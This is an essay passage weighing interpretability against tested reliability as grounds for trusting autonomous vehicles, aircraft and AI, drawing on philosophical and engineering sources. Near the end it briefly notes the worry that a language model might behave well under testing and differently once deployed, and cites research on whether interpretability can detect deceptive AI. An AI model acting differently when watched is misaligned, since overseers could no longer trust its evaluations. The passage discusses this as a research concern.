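Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilizes mood. The philosopher Alex John London uses these examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors have also harmed patients with useless treatments based on a plausible mechanism. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, carefully measuring results is a better guide than an explanation, and that the same applies to diagnostic software.

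Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), questions whether interpretability is a goal in itself. People want it because they want decisions to be justified, fair and open to correction, and she argues that there are often other ways to achieve this. For example, an investigator who suspects that a braking policy neglects children could study its training data and test it with simulated children of different sizes, without understanding its weights.

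Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* that evidence of reliability should take the place of an explanation, because people are justified in believing the output of a reliable process. This evidence can come from verification and validation, robustness analysis, a record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add that a reliable result does not settle what anyone should do with it. A correct forecast that braking hard will injure a passenger does not determine whether a shuttle should brake hard to avoid a dog.

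*Trust in AI* (2022) claims that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interaction with the system as a black box is both. A person writes down a contract, then collects evidence of any kind about the system's behaviour and estimates how likely the system is to meet the contract.

Explanations do need to be checked against behaviour. Researchers changed the games that some networks had learned to play, watched what happened, and found that some heat maps of those networks were misleading. If an explanation needs confirmation from tests, it is natural to ask why the tests aren't enough.

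Test results are enough to justify trust in an autonomous system only if future conditions resemble the test conditions. According to Jacovi and colleagues, trust in a system's record is trust in the evaluation behind it. Similarly, in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of how industry uses interpretability methods, many practitioners said that aggregate statistics could not be the only way to validate a model.

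The comparison with medicine is also weaker for rare failures. A trial can establish that aspirin relieves headaches because thousands of patients with headaches can report the result within hours. Side effects that occur once in a million patients are usually found only after approval. For aircraft and cars, failures about that rare matter most.

### Do machines face a stricter standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect a double standard. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, they point out that people explain their decisions by referring to beliefs and aims, not to the activity of their brain cells. A driver might say "I braked because I thought the child would run out", and a court would accept this. Zerilli and colleagues see no good reason to ask a machine for a more detailed account. On this view, it would be enough to know that the shuttle braked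 because it had classified a shadow as a child.

Scale could still justify a stricter standard. If 10,000 shuttles run the same network, they share its faults, and a single unusual weather pattern could trigger one of those faults across a city in one morning, whereas 10,000 human drivers have different weaknesses. A shared network also has an advantage, since one repair improves every shuttle, while each new human driver has to learn from scratch. Scale is therefore a clearer reason for longer testing and gradual introduction than for demanding explanations.

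Explanations from people and machines also differ in their value as evidence. When a driver says he did not see the cyclist, other people know from their own experience what that is like and when it tends to happen. A driving model's written explanation may have no connection with how the model chose its path. If so, asking the model only for the kind of explanation that people give would provide less assurance than asking a person for it.

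### Failures too rare to measure

The reliability view works only if someone can demonstrate the reliability. Aviation authorities commonly require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The calculation for crash-free simulation runs also applies to hours of operation. It gives the *rule of three*, under which 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p per hour requires about 3/p hours of testing without a failure.

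Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running day and night, the test would take 340 years. If one failure occurred, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) used this kind of calculation for conventional programs, so its argument applies to readable code as much as to neural networks. Aviation dealt with the problem by relying on disciplined development and review, which provide little assurance for a network.

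Road traffic has a less demanding standard. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour twelve and a half years. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, showing it would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

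Those who favour demonstrated reliability have three answers.

Simulation is much faster than driving. If 1,000 computers each simulate 1,000 hours of driving per hour, they complete three billion hours in about four months. Testers can also concentrate on dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. But if the simulator leaves out something that causes one fatal failure per 100 million real hours, no number of simulated hours will reveal it. The tester would need to know that such omissions cause less than one failure per billion hours, which is as hard to measure as the original rate.

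Redundancy lowers the reliability each part needs. Suppose two independent systems can each stop the shuttle, and each fails in one hour out of 100,000. The chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, which is ten times better than the aviation limit, and testing each system takes only 300,000 hours. But if just 1% of failures affect both systems, they fail together in one hour out of ten million, which is 100 times worse than the limit. Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot establish independence, because measuring such rare joint failures takes as long as testing the whole system.

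Understanding how two systems work can provide evidence that they will fail independently, which testing alone cannot provide. If one system is a network that uses cameras and the other is a readable rule that uses radar, engineers can argue from how each works that glare will not disable both. This argument doesn't give an exact probability that both will fail, but it is better evidence of independence than two networks trained on the same images could provide.

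**Monitoring in service** gathers test evidence from a growing fleet. A fleet of 10,000 cars, rather than Kalra and Paddock's hundred, would drive the 275 million miles in less than seven weeks. Nonfatal crashes also provide evidence sooner than deaths do. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless operation with human driving and found significantly fewer crashes with serious injuries. That is about a fifth of the distance required to test for deaths.

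Monitoring works well for cars but poorly for aircraft, because even 10,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 80 years to reach three billion hours. It also exposes the public to risk while the evidence accumulates. An operator can limit this risk by starting in a small area with safety drivers. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), riders said that this kind of gradual testing made them trust robotaxis more.

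If engineers retrain the network every month, the miles driven by each version count as evidence for the next only if the two behave alike in the situations that matter. Developers can argue that they do if they know what the retraining changed. Otherwise, they may have to start counting miles again.

### Can a proof take the place of both?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach that relies on neither readable networks nor billions of test hours. It has three components. A *world model* describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as less than one collision in a billion hours.

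If it works, this approach is not limited by the rule of three, because a proof covers every case in the model, however rare. The network can also stay opaque, since a small program can check the proof without explaining the policy. People still have to read the world model and the specification, but not the weights. This is an advantage only if they understand what they read, and experiments on temporal logic suggest that people often misjudge what a specification permits.

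In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that the world model is the weak point, because proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world. Physical systems are often too complicated to model in full, and nobody can measure their starting conditions completely and precisely, so a proof based on an approximate model applies only to that approximation. Wan and colleagues similarly conclude that formal checks on robots offer strong guarantees only when their criteria, measurements and assumptions about motion fit the task.

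Supporters can build some of this uncertainty into the model. The shuttle's stopping distance is 12 metres if the brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres per second every second. To allow for wet leaves, engineers could assume a deceleration of 1.5, which raises the distance to 15 metres, or 1, which raises it to 21. They could also add a monitor that measures the real deceleration and lowers the speed limit when the deceleration is too small.

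Every such allowance reduces performance, and a shuttle that brakes for anything within 21 metres may be useless in a busy street. Allowances also cover only the problems engineers have anticipated. Still, Dickson's objection has limited force against the shuttle, because people have measured braking for a century and can keep measuring it. The objection is much stronger against plans to prove that an advanced AI will not cause harm through biology or its influence on people, because no comparable models of either exist. Most of the disagreement concerns these broader uses.

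Researchers are having a related debate about large language models, with the added worry that a model might behave well in tests and differently afterwards. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, compares the goal to an MRI scan and hopes that interpretability can reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that it will become so reliable. He argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers cannot be sure they have found everything in a network and should use these methods as one layer of protection among several. Hendrycks and Hiscott are more sceptical in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think such systems are too complex to reduce to small, understandable mechanisms, and prefer to study large-scale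 patterns in a network's activity.

### Where the sides part

The disagreement arises partly because people are asked to trust different things. Rudin's best-known example is a score that affects whether someone goes to prison. That person has a claim to reasons for their own score, which a low average error rate does not provide. London writes about diagnoses, where most patients would rather have a correct answer than a comprehensible one. A shuttle's decision to brake is closer to the diagnosis, although someone injured in a crash may also want reasons.

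Who has to decide whether to trust the system also matters. Passengers can rely on other people's judgment. The riders in the robotaxi study trusted the cars partly because they trusted the government that regulates them. Jacovi and colleagues accept this as a legitimate basis for trust, as long as the experts are trustworthy. The final authority has nobody to defer to, so it most needs to know whether the tests would reveal a fault. A supervisor needs a warning of the next failure more than an overall failure rate.

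How much trust a record of good behaviour justifies depends on the system's intended use. A warehouse robot that works behind a fence, on a floor that never changes, can build a convincing record in a few months, and its failures may only damage boxes. For an aircraft, the record will always be too short, so everyone has to rely on some argument about how the system works. The sides then disagree about whether this argument must explain the network's internal workings or can cover only the readable parts around it.

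They also want explanations for different purposes. A developer looking for faults wants an explanation to expose a bad policy, and can check the result by running the policy. A company trying to reassure customers may be satisfied when trust goes up, as it did for the agent that never managed to make coffee. If an explanation reveals a serious fault, people should trust that policy less, but this would count as a failure in a study that defines success only as higher ratings.
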